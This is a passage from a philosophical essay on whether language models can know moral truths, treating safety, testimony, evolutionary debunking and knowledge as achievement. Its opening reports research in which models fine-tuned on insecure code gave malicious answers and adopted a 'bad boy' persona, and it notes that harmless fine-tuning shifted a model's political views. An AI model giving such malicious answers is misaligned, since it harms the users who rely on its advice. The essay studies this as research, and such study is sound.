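It is also unclear how many of these answers express false moral beliefs. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model might give such an answer without believing it is right, just as a villain in a novel may know that robbing banks is wrong. One of their models described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona, which suggests that it could still tell good from bad. They also found that training on 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. That is hardly enough to teach a model morality from scratch, so its earlier moral views had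 probably survived.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) came closer to measuring moral opinions. Terry trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy was trained on only about a hundred examples, all harmless. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and asked both to rate nine political positions from 0 to 9.

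Both copies changed, but mostly in the same way and in no clear partisan direction. They became more favourable to both gun rights and abortion. The original model had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, and both copies now sometimes gave it a 1. When Terry asked why, some replies defended the low score, but one said it should have been a 9 and another said marriage equality was a basic human right. The copies may have become less coherent without acquiring new opinions. They may also have learned to give opinions at all, since the original model usually said it had none and every training example stated a preference.

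People sometimes change many views at once too. A religious convert may revise opinions on drink, sex and war within a few months. But converts usually learn a doctrine that connects these subjects, which takes far longer than reading a hundred sentences about sports teams. American adults who change a survey answer also tend to drift back to the old one. In this respect, the moral answers of at least some models are easier to redirect than those of adults.

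### When does a possible alteration make a belief unsafe?

No published work seems to address whether the possibility of altering a model later makes its present beliefs unsafe, so the argument has to start from the definition of safety. An alteration matters only if it could easily have happened and the altered model would still be using the same method.

Deliberate alteration usually fails both tests. Suppose a cult could brainwash a woman into approving of slavery but has no interest in her. She still knows that slavery is wrong. If the cult moved next door and began to recruit, her knowledge might be at risk, but brainwashing would still be a different method of forming beliefs from the one she uses now. Williamson treats judging with and without a mind-altering drug as different methods, and fine-tuning a model on bad advice to corrupt it seems much like giving a person such a drug.

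The possibility that someone may retrain a model next year is a reason to test it again then, but it doesn't show that the model's present moral verdict is right only by luck. Similarly, a historian who may lose her knowledge of Rome to a stroke next year still has that knowledge today.

Unlike a person, a model can be downloaded and copied, and anyone who does this can alter the copy without changing the original. Some people do, so the altered copies and their mistakes are real. Such a copy is a very similar believer to the original because it has almost the same weights. But if someone has trained it to give dangerous advice, it no longer forms its verdicts in a similar way, so its mistakes don't count against the original, just as a brainwashed twin's mistakes wouldn't count against her sister.

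Accidents are more worrying because developers often choose new post-training data, and a batch that harmed a model's moral judgment unnoticed would produce an error by the same method that produced the actual model. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that severe damage of this kind is unlikely. Text written by people, unlike the bad advice generated for the experiment, caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Developers would also probably notice a chatbot that recommended robbing banks or approved of slavery, and would not release it.

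Developers would be less likely to notice a changed verdict on euthanasia or on lying to spare someone's feelings, because they have no agreed answer to check it against. This makes Terry's small study more relevant to safety than the experiments with insecure code. Developers look out for malicious examples, but they wouldn't think to screen a list of favourite teams for its effect on views about marriage. However, Terry trained only on examples of this kind, and a hundred of them among millions of others would probably have much less effect.

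That models are easy to redirect therefore gives us little extra reason to doubt that they know slavery is wrong. It gives us more reason to doubt that they know the answers to disputed moral questions, or to precise ones such as how much we owe to others or when a good motive excuses a lie. A model's answers to these questions may depend on training data that seemed unrelated, while an adult's answers seldom change for such reasons.

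A model in post-training is still being formed, so it is fairer to compare it with a child than with an adult. A child's views may depend on a teacher's remark or on which friend moved away. Identical twins from the same home can end up disagreeing about equality, and usually nobody can say why. If we consider how different training would have changed a model's beliefs, we also have to consider how a different childhood would have changed an adult's. On disputed questions, neither then looks very safe.

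## Do beliefs learned from human text inherit the safety of their sources?

Children learn most of their moral beliefs from other people, such as parents and teachers, and models learn most of theirs from what millions of people have written. This suggests a defence of AI moral knowledge. If a station guard knows when the last train leaves and tells you, you usually come to know it too. Similarly, if people know that slavery is wrong and have written so, perhaps a model that learns from their writing also knows it.

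### From speaker to hearer

Philosophers call what we learn from other people's word "testimony". Madison's *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony* uses Charlie Pelling's definition, on which testimony is safe if the speaker does not say the same thing falsely on the same basis in any close case. The guard's answer is safe if he has checked today's timetable. As with belief, we should also count close cases in which the speaker answers the same question falsely. Otherwise, anyone who said "slavery is wrong" would count as a safe source.

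A hearer gets a safe belief if the speaker's answer is safe, the hearer understands it, and the hearer could not easily have relied on a bad source instead. Suppose half the guards at the station enjoy misleading tourists, and you happen to ask an honest one. His answer is safe, but your belief isn't, because you could easily have asked a dishonest guard. Tom's belief is unsafe for the same reason when he picks the one working thermometer from the box.

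Madison argues that no belief can be safe if it rests on unsafe testimony alone. The main test of this claim is an example from Sanford Goldberg. Frank pours away the leftover milk every morning but keeps the empty carton in the fridge until noon. Today he forgot to pour the milk away. His sister Mary sees the carton, assumes there is milk in it and tells her son Sonny so. She is right by luck, but Frank overhears her and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. Goldberg concludes that Sonny's belief is safe even though Mary's testimony is not. Madison replies that if Sonny's belief is safe, that is partly because Frank is there, so the belief doesn't rest on Mary's testimony alone.

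Background knowledge can do the same job as Frank. In an example of Pelling's, John phones to say he can see a red barn. He could easily have been wrong, because the area is full of fake barns that were red until yesterday. But you know someone has since painted all the fakes blue, so you can safely believe him.

No published work seems to apply these conditions to a model's moral beliefs, but the examples carry over fairly well. Much of the web is unsafe testimony. Developers who test a model play Frank's part. A model is also trained on far more text than any of the people who wrote it have read, so it may be able to use some of their writing to catch mistakes in the rest. It might also know something that none of them knew. Horvath argues in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* that a hearer can gain knowledge from a chain of speakers even if nobody in the chain had any other source of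 knowledge on the matter.

Moral testimony may be a special case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, everyone agrees that a friend's word can justify you in believing that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that it can justify you in believing that eating beef is wrong. If it can't, a model that merely takes people's word for moral claims doesn't inherit moral knowledge from them, and the same is true of a child who merely takes her parents' word.

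### Did evolution fix our moral beliefs?

Learning moral beliefs from human text helps make them safe only if the human beliefs are safe. One reason to think some human moral beliefs are safe comes from philosophers called "debunkers", who think our moral beliefs are unjustified. They argue that natural selection shaped these beliefs because they helped our ancestors cooperate and raise children, whether or not the beliefs were true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare this to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it.

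This pill differs from the one that unpredictably produces either a belief or its opposite. Anyone who takes the baobab pill ends up with the same belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras make a similar point about evolution. Debunkers say that the best explanation of our moral beliefs doesn't imply that they are true. That gives us no reason to think we could easily have believed something else. Debunkers themselves often suggest the opposite, that evolution bound us to hold at least some of our moral beliefs whether or not they are true. If those beliefs are also necessarily true, they look safe. (If they are false, evolution has only made them stable.)

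The belief that people should help relatives and return favours is a good candidate for this kind of anchor, since Curry and colleagues found approval of both almost everywhere. Opposition to slavery is not a good candidate, because people with the same evolved psychology as ours kept slaves for thousands of years.

The human moral beliefs that AIs learn from may themselves be accidental. Clarke-Doane and Baras, crediting Barkhausen (2016), accept that if the explanation of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, the beliefs could too. Mogensen argues that our moral outlook does reflect accidents of our ancestry, and compares it to a whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tails, while fish have vertical ones, because whales descend from land mammals that flexed their spines up and down as they ran. Evolution adapted the spine they already had, so the difference isn't explained by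 horizontal tails being better for swimming. Mogensen thinks that accidents of this kind, rather than natural selection's failure to track moral truth, should trouble us about the origins of morality.

But a creature from a different evolutionary line is a distant case by the standard Srinivasan applied to Darwin's bee people. Mogensen can accept this, since he thinks contingency undermines belief through disagreement. For safety, cultural evolution matters more. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote an argument by Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong (2012) that competition between groups has produced very different moral systems that all help a society hold together, and that the same process can easily lead to any of them. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster likewise concludes that debunkers should look beyond evolution to other parts of the history of our moral beliefs.

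Evolution influences a language model mainly through what people write. If humans had evolved differently, their writing would have been different too, so this contingency affects both people and models. But a different corpus could change a model's moral beliefs more than a different upbringing would change a person's. A child who grows up on a plantation keeps whatever evolution gave her, perhaps including some sympathy for a person in pain, while a model trained on the slaveholders' library has only the books to learn from. The model may still learn that it is good to help relatives, because slaveholders believed that too, and a developer would have to filter human writing very heavily to remove that belief.

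### Inheriting our mistakes

Evolution may also have anchored false beliefs. Dale and Saad describe arguments against several attitudes that natural selection may have favoured, including the desire for retribution and the view that animals matter less than people. If either is a mistake, a model that learns from human judgments will probably inherit it.

Dale and Saad consider whether the usual ways of training a model could prevent this. A model that imitates people will copy their mistakes unless those people have already corrected them. Developers could train it on expert responses to debunking arguments, but the experts disagree. Human feedback works well when an answer is easier to judge than to produce. For example, people who can't do a backflip can still say which of two attempts looks more like one, and about a thousand such comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to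 do it. Moral mistakes are harder to spot, and raters who share a mistake found in the training text can't be relied on to correct it. Most adults have received feedback on their conduct all their lives, but Dale and Saad would not base an important decision on how an untrained adult responds to a debunking argument.

A model that took debunking arguments seriously could go wrong in other ways. After learning to reject favouritism towards our own species, it might also reject special concern for friends and family. It might also apply these arguments to its own training, since its values came from people who were shaped by natural selection and who often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this to a strict upbringing that backfires. They would rather a model changed its values too little than too much, provided people could correct it later, because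 a bad change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers show them invented evidence that evolution gave us the belief that early death is bad for reasons unconnected to any moral fact. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to stop it. This protects against a mistake that only one or two members make. But copies of one model learned from the same text, so they may all make the same mistake even when they are assigned different outlooks.

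### Does a broad corpus cancel out errors?

A large corpus combines far more people's views than any upbringing does. If 101 sources independently answer a yes-or-no moral question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785.

Real sources are seldom independent. People who live in the same era read many of the same books and grow up under similar laws. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an error common to the whole era makes each source only 40% reliable. When that happens, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Its overall chance of being right is therefore

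0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 79%.

A single source would be right 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time, so pooling still helps a good deal. But even a million sources could not raise the pooled accuracy above 80%, because when the era is wrong, extra sources only make a wrong majority more likely. A large majority also doesn't show that the era is right, since we should expect a split of about 61 to 40 in either case.

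These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones without already knowing the moral answers. They still suggest that a broad corpus can prevent mistakes that are common around one person but not across the country. A child with a bigoted father and a bigoted teacher may hear mostly bigoted views, while a model trained on the whole country's writing would also learn from people who don't share them. On questions where most of the country is wrong, the model may do no better than the child.

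Even a corpus that includes several eras has far more text from recent decades than from earlier centuries, so a model is most likely to share the mistakes of our own time. Training can make this worse by exaggerating the majority view, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If most people today are badly wrong about eating meat, for example, a model trained on what they write may well be wrong about it too.

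We might hope that agreement among separately trained models is better evidence. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a striking similarity among seven base models. The study used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read roughly 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average activity on contrasting ones. This gave a direction in the network's activity that represented the foundation. They then tested whether the direction could identify Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation.

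The directions separated labelled posts from comparison posts in all 35 combinations of model and foundation, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers report that a labelled post outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time in each, where chance would be 50%, using whichever layer of each network separated the posts best. They also tested post-trained versions of the seven models. In 68 of 70 combinations, pushing a model's activity along one of these directions changed its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the push, so the directions seem to affect what models say.

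This is good evidence that the models learned similar moral concepts from similar text, but it doesn't show that their moral beliefs are true. The researchers compared the models with people's labels, not with the moral facts. A model can recognise an appeal to loyalty without being right about when loyalty matters. A network trained on horoscopes might separate the twelve zodiac signs just as well, even though astrology is false. The slaveholders' model would probably learn the five foundations too, since slaveholders wrote a lot about authority and loyalty.

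### Can a model correct its sources?

A model could do better than follow the majority of its sources if it could work out which of them were wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that truths form a connected web into which lies don't fit. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, explains how this could help a model trained on flawed text. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross, and you know it isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. You can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Connections like this also expose falsehoods. A detective can catch witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because sooner or later it conflicts with something the detective knows. This may be why a few flat-earth tracts would probably not mislead a model trained on a broad corpus.

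Queloz doubts that this works as well in ethics, because of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, such as truthfulness and kindness, which can conflict and have no common unit of measurement. If two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false. But a comforting lie may be good because it is kind and bad because it is dishonest, and neither belief is a mistake. Someone who decides to tell the truth may still regret the hurt it causes, which is a way of recognising that kindness mattered too. If pluralists are right, a conflict between moral beliefs is often not a sign of error, and a model that removed every conflict would distort the truth.

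Some researchers have built conflicts of this kind into a model called Kaleido. It was trained on 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties, each linked to one of 31,000 situations. When asked about a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it can list both honesty and the friend's well-being. But GPT-4 generated the examples, so Kaleido's relevance score for a value mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention it. Queloz concludes that even a pluralist model can't use the connections between moral truths to fill the gaps in its training data.

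This is more worrying for some questions than for others. Queloz claims only that moral truths are partly unsystematic, and many moral beliefs do have to be consistent with each other. Slave societies treated enslaved people as property but also put them on trial for crimes, as if they were responsible adults. A pluralist needn't treat this as a conflict between two genuine values, and a model trained on both the slave laws and abolitionist writing could detect that something was wrong. But consistency alone wouldn't determine which belief to change, because a slaveholder could also become consistent by denying that enslaved people were responsible for anything. On euthanasia, where mercy and respect for life may both matter, looking for inconsistencies will probably help less.

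People who reflect on what they were taught also have to start from what already seems obvious to them. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* argues that reflection needs a foundation of its own and that moral realists can't give it one.

### Does a model need feelings?

People may be able to check their moral beliefs against their reactions to what they witness, which language models can't do in training. Someone brought up to think slavery harmless might see a whipping and be horrified. A model learns about whippings only from what people have recorded. If those records are misleading, it may have no feelings of its own that would lead it to doubt them, so its moral beliefs could go wrong more easily. Nobody knows whether models feel anything, but the argument is plausible even if they do, because a model in training is never present when someone is being hurt.

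Feelings are not a very reliable check, however. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has grown up believing that it is wicked to help a runaway slave. When he has the chance to turn in his friend Jim, who has run away, he can't bring himself to do it. He decides that he is wicked, rather than that slavery is wrong. His sympathy changes what he does but not his moral belief. Many real children who saw whippings on plantations still grew up to defend slavery.

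Feelings can also cause moral mistakes. Many people once felt disgust at interracial marriage and took this as a sign it was wrong. A model that felt no disgust would have one less reason to make that mistake, though it could still copy the verdicts of people who felt it.

A model might also benefit from people's feelings without having any itself. Frederick Douglass and Harriet Jacobs escaped from slavery and wrote books about what it had done to them, which changed the minds of readers who had never seen a plantation. The study of moral foundations partly supports this reply, because its models learned to distinguish moral concerns using only language.

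But the reply works only if the corpus includes such books. The slaveholders' library would leave out Douglass and Jacobs, and a model trained on it would have no other way to learn what they said. A slaveholder's child might never read them either, but she could hear directly from the people her father enslaved.

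## Is safety the right test?

Suppose repeated training runs convinced everyone that a model's verdict on slavery was safe. A critic might still complain that the developers chose this verdict to help sales, or that nothing in the training depended on what is right or wrong. Some philosophers think such complaints don't undermine a safe belief. Others think a belief can be safe and still defective, and a recent paper argues that knowledge doesn't require safety.

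### When does evidence undermine a belief?

Suppose Abe, whom you trust, tells you that a bridge is closed. If Ben then tells you it is open, he gives you evidence that your belief is false. If he tells you instead that Abe makes things up, he takes away your reason for thinking the bridge is closed but gives you no evidence that it is open. Philosophers say the first kind of evidence rebuts a belief and the second undermines it. Facts about a model's training can usually only undermine its moral beliefs. For example, the fact that raters preferred answers condemning slavery is not evidence that slavery is permissible.

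Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle they call Modal Security, which holds that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or to doubt that it is sensitive. They argue that if evidence counts against a belief without suggesting that it is false, the evidence must show that the belief lacks some other important feature, and safety and sensitivity are leading candidates. The principle also fits clear cases. If you learn that you took the pill that unpredictably produces either a belief or its opposite, you have reason to doubt that your belief is safe. The principle implies that only doubts about safety can undermine the belief that slavery is wrong, since any belief in a necessary truth is sensitive on the standard account.

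If the principle is true, many facts about training that look suspicious don't undermine a model's verdicts. Once we have good reason to think a verdict is safe, learning that the model's raters were bored or badly paid undermines it only if this suggests that the training could easily have produced a false answer. The same goes for a woman's belief that slavery is wrong when she learns that she first opposed it to please her parents.

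The principle has limits that Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge. Misleading evidence can undermine a safe belief. If an expert wrongly told us that half of all seeds reversed the verdict, we would have reason to doubt the verdict until someone corrected the mistake. And evidence that a belief is unsafe doesn't always undermine it. Suppose you learn that a mad scientist rolled a die and would have put your brain in a vat if it had landed on anything but a six. You should still believe that you have hands, even though you could easily have been wrong.

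In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke (2023) ask what reason we could have to think a moral belief is safe. In their example, Dan believes that promises create obligations. He can argue that they do so in every case close to the actual one, and that evolution would not easily have given him the opposite belief, so he could not easily have been wrong. But his claim that promises create obligations in all those cases is itself a moral belief. If facts about evolution undermine Dan's moral beliefs, they undermine this one too, and he loses his reason for thinking his original belief is safe.

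A debunker can therefore accept a weak version of Modal Security, which says that undermining evidence need only remove our grounds for thinking a belief is safe. A stronger version, which says that the evidence must show the belief is unsafe, would block the debunker's argument but is too demanding. Suppose a stranger tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she believes him because a friend vouches for him. If she learns that the friend is untrustworthy, she should give up the belief, even though the stranger may be perfectly reliable.

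The same problem arises for models. To conclude that a model's stable verdict against slavery is also safe, we have to assume that slavery is wrong, which is one of our own moral beliefs. Modal Security may protect the model's verdict from doubts about its training, but not from a doubt that also applies to human moral beliefs.

### A model that could not have erred

Imagine that the founder of an AI company likes the rhythm of the sentence "slavery is wrong" and has never wondered whether it is true. He has his engineers train every model until it condemns slavery, regardless of its training data, raters or random seed. His taste is so fixed that he could not easily have preferred a different sentence. Slavery could not have been permissible, and the model could not easily have said that it was, so its verdict is safe on the simplest definition. Yet it is hard to believe that the model knows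 slavery is wrong.

Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss two similar cases about prime numbers. In the first, Jan's computer is stuck and calls every number prime, like the calculator in Ball's example. The last ten numbers he entered happened to be prime, but he could easily have entered one that wasn't, so his beliefs are unsafe. The founder's model would be like Jan's computer if the engineers had trained it to call every labour practice wrong. It would then condemn paid apprenticeship too.

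In the second case, adapted from the philosopher David Faraci, Aya learns that her computer has been generating its answers at random. But it gives the same correct answers in every possible world, so neither she nor the computer could have gone wrong. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that her method may be to trust a random number generator, and that method usually leads to mistakes. They also doubt that the case makes sense, since a device that gives the same answers in every possible world is hardly random.

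To make his model as secure as Aya's computer, the founder would need a list of true verdicts on serfdom, debt bondage and every similar question. He would have to like each verdict for its sound, in circumstances where he could not easily have liked a different list. This is conceivable, but only just. Even then, someone who thinks safety is what matters could describe the model's method as learning whatever sentences somebody finds pleasing, which is a very unsafe method.

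So a defender of safety can probably explain why the model lacks knowledge. But the explanation depends on describing the method broadly, and the main reason to do so seems to be that we already think the model doesn't know. A more direct explanation is that the founder's reason for choosing the verdict had nothing to do with slavery.

### Does a belief need a link to the facts?

Korman and Locke (2020) defend this sort of explanation in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*. In one of their cases, some Martians convince Jack that they are brilliant and tell him that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. The Martians have never studied physics and say this only because they like the sound of the word "proton". A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told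 him anything else. The laws of physics ensure that protons do cause such streaks. When Jack learns all this, he could reason that his belief is true in every close case and therefore safe. But Korman and Locke think he clearly should give it up, because he now knows that the facts about protons played no part in why he holds it.

They conclude that evidence can undermine a belief directly, by showing that the belief and the facts don't explain each other. Their first formulation is too strict. If you see a fire in the fireplace, you can reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, though that smoke didn't cause your belief. They therefore suggest requiring only that some facts of the relevant kind help explain the belief, as earlier observations of smoke and chimneys do here. They admit that the relevant kind is hard to define. A belief about tomorrow's sunset is reasonable,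 but if it is classed as a belief about the future, no facts of that kind explain it.

In *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, Faraci (2019) similarly argues that a belief's truth is more than a coincidence only if the right sort of explanation connects the belief with the truth.

Clarke-Doane and Baras think we demand a link between beliefs and facts because, in ordinary cases, a missing link tends to come with a risk of error. If someone hallucinates a glass of water, the lack of a link between the water and the belief is a sign that the belief could easily have been false. They say the risk of error is what worries us, and we wrongly keep worrying about the missing link when there is no such risk. They would rather have a safe belief without a link than an unsafe belief with one.

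They could also answer Jack's case as they answer Jan's. Korman and Locke's test for safety is whether Jack could easily have been wrong about this particular claim. If the test also covers similar claims, his belief looks unsafe, because Martians who choose words for their sound would probably mislead him about other particles. Korman and Locke could change the case so that the Martians' tastes match the truth about every particle, but it would then be almost as strange as Aya's.

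If Korman and Locke are right, the important question is whether moral facts help to explain the moral beliefs of people and models. They think their argument leaves realists with three options, listed in the first three rows of the next table. They discuss only people, but the options seem to extend to models that learn from human writing.

| View of moral facts | Do they help explain a person's belief that slavery is wrong? | Do they help explain a model's? |
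|---|---|---|
| They are natural facts, such as facts about suffering. | Yes, if that suffering led people to condemn slavery. | Yes, if the model learned from what those people wrote. |
| A designer knew them and gave people the ability to recognise them. | Yes, through that ability. | Yes, through the writing of people who used it. |
| People grasp them by something like perception. | Yes, if someone grasped this one. | Yes, at second hand. |
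| They explain nothing. | No | No |

Each of these views gives the same answer for people and models, provided that a link can pass from writers to readers, as it does when we learn history from books. The founder's model is an exception because his taste in sentences breaks the link. If a company trained its model to condemn slavery in order to boost sales, that would not necessarily break the link. Its customers might object to a pro-slavery chatbot because of what they know about slavery, in which case the moral facts would help explain the company's choice.

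Differences in fragility matter less on this view. Korman and Locke suggest that a lack of safety undermines a belief only by indicating that the link is missing. If three seeds in a hundred would have produced models that approve of slavery, the other ninety-seven models might still have learned that slavery is wrong from people who saw what it did.

### Protons, electrons and moral truths

The dispute so far rests largely on opinions about strange cases. Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, tries to settle it by asking how scientists choose between theories. If a friend says a coin landed heads fifty times in a row, we have reason to doubt either that the coin is fair or that the friend is telling the truth, because fifty heads from a fair coin would be a huge coincidence. Bhogal thinks moral non-naturalism has a similar problem, because if moral facts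 cause nothing, it is a huge coincidence that our moral beliefs match them. We therefore have reason to reject either non-naturalism or the claim that our moral beliefs match the moral facts.

A defender of non-naturalism can reply that the match is harmless because it could not easily have failed. Bhogal answers with an example from physics. Protons and electrons have exactly equal and opposite charges. If a theory treated the two charges as separate basic laws with nothing connecting them, they still could not easily have failed to match, because laws of nature could not easily have been different. If particles have their charges essentially, the match is also trivially sensitive, as a belief in a necessary truth is. But we would still have good reason to look for a better theory. Physicists do the same with the mass of the Higgs boson, which is small only because several large contributions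 almost cancel out. Showing that the laws require the cancellation wouldn't satisfy them.

This is a good reason to think that explanation matters in science even when nothing could easily have been different. It is less clear that the same is true in morality. One reply is that laws of nature fix both charges, whereas our moral beliefs could have been different even if moral truths could not. Bhogal considers this reply but doubts that anyone can turn the difference into a defence. In a companion paper, *What's the coincidence in debunking?*, Bhogal also rejects the popular reply that survival explains both why we believe we should feed our children and why it is good to do so, arguing that two facts can have a common explanation and still match by coincidence.

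Bhogal's conclusion is about moral beliefs as a whole. Committed non-naturalists would have to accept that many of them are false, but Bhogal takes no position on whether any particular belief, such as that slavery is wrong, is justified. The argument also gives no reason to think that models' moral beliefs are in a worse position than people's. Models largely agree with people about morality because they learned from human writing. If human moral beliefs match the truth by chance, models' beliefs would largely match it too, without a second coincidence.

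### Who deserves the credit?

A belief can be safe and well supported and still seem to fall short of knowledge. In a blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a belief, based on Newton's laws, that certain asteroids won't collide. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but they happen to give the right answer here, and the belief is arguably true in all close cases. Schwarz denies that it is knowledge.

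Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, explains cases of this kind by treating knowledge as an achievement. Someone who knows something deserves credit for being right, just as an archer deserves credit for hitting a target through skill. Klenk imagines a princess who believes everything in a green book because she loves the colour green. Her father, the king, can always predict which book she will like and has his mathematicians fill it with only true mathematical statements. Her beliefs are safe, but the credit for their truth belongs to the king and his mathematicians.

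Like Clarke-Doane and Baras, Klenk accepts that evolution gives us no reason to doubt the safety of our most basic moral beliefs, such as that survival is good. But if evolution fixed these beliefs and our own abilities contributed nothing, we are like the princess. Klenk argues that learning this would undermine the beliefs themselves, because it would give us reason to think we lack moral knowledge. Modal Security would then be false. He doesn't claim that evolution has undermined them, because that depends on how much our abilities contributed.

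The founder's model resembles the princess. A model that can recognise unfamiliar forms of bondage deserves more credit, even though its developers gave it that ability, just as a pupil deserves credit for using what a teacher taught her. Klenk accepts that people can learn from what others tell them, partly because they use their own abilities to judge when to rely on it. Not choosing its corpus doesn't set a model apart, since small children don't choose their parents. On this view, testing models and people on new cases would be a better way to find out whether they have moral knowledge than counting how many variants disagree.

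### Can knowledge survive a near miss?

Klenk requires something in addition to safety, so his argument cannot help a model whose verdict is unsafe. Guindon's argument in *Luck and normative achievements* (2025) could help, because he also thinks of knowledge as an achievement and points out that other achievements don't have to be safe.

One of Guindon's examples is about doing the right thing for the right reasons. Danny runs into a burning house to rescue a dog. Her elderly neighbours are almost always at home, but today they are out. If they had been in, she would still have saved the dog instead of them, which would have been wrong. Danny could easily have acted wrongly, but he thinks she deserves full credit for what she did.

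Guindon makes the same point about justified belief and then about knowledge. Efe is preparing her gallery for Fahim's birthday party. She plans to paint its red walls white and light them with red spotlights, so they will still look red. But the hardware shop gives her blue paint by mistake, and she leaves the walls as they are. Fahim arrives, sees the red walls and believes they are red. He could easily have seen white walls under red light and formed the same belief, which would have been false. Guindon thinks Fahim obviously knows the walls are red. If so, knowledge doesn't require safety.

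There are two good replies. Williamson, who describes methods narrowly, could say that seeing red walls in ordinary light is a different method from seeing white walls in red light, which would make Fahim's belief safe. The analogy with other achievements can also be disputed, since von Kriegstein's *Succeeding competently* (2020) includes a safety condition in its account of achievement. Guindon's argument is still a serious challenge to anyone who describes methods broadly, and the safety objection to AI moral knowledge requires describing them that way.

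If Guindon is right, the first premise of that objection is false for both people and models. A model that reached its verdict through its own abilities could still know that slavery is wrong, even if other seeds would have produced a model that approved of it. The same would be true of a woman who was nearly adopted by a family of racists.

Guindon leaves open whether actual hazards are worse than merely possible ones. Many philosophers think that someone looking at the only real barn among fakes doesn't know that it is a barn. The fakes are an actual hazard, whereas Efe's was merely possible, because she never painted her walls. An unused seed is like the paint she never bought, but a corpus with thousands of pages defending slavery is more like the fake barns, as is a town where most of the neighbours defend slavery.
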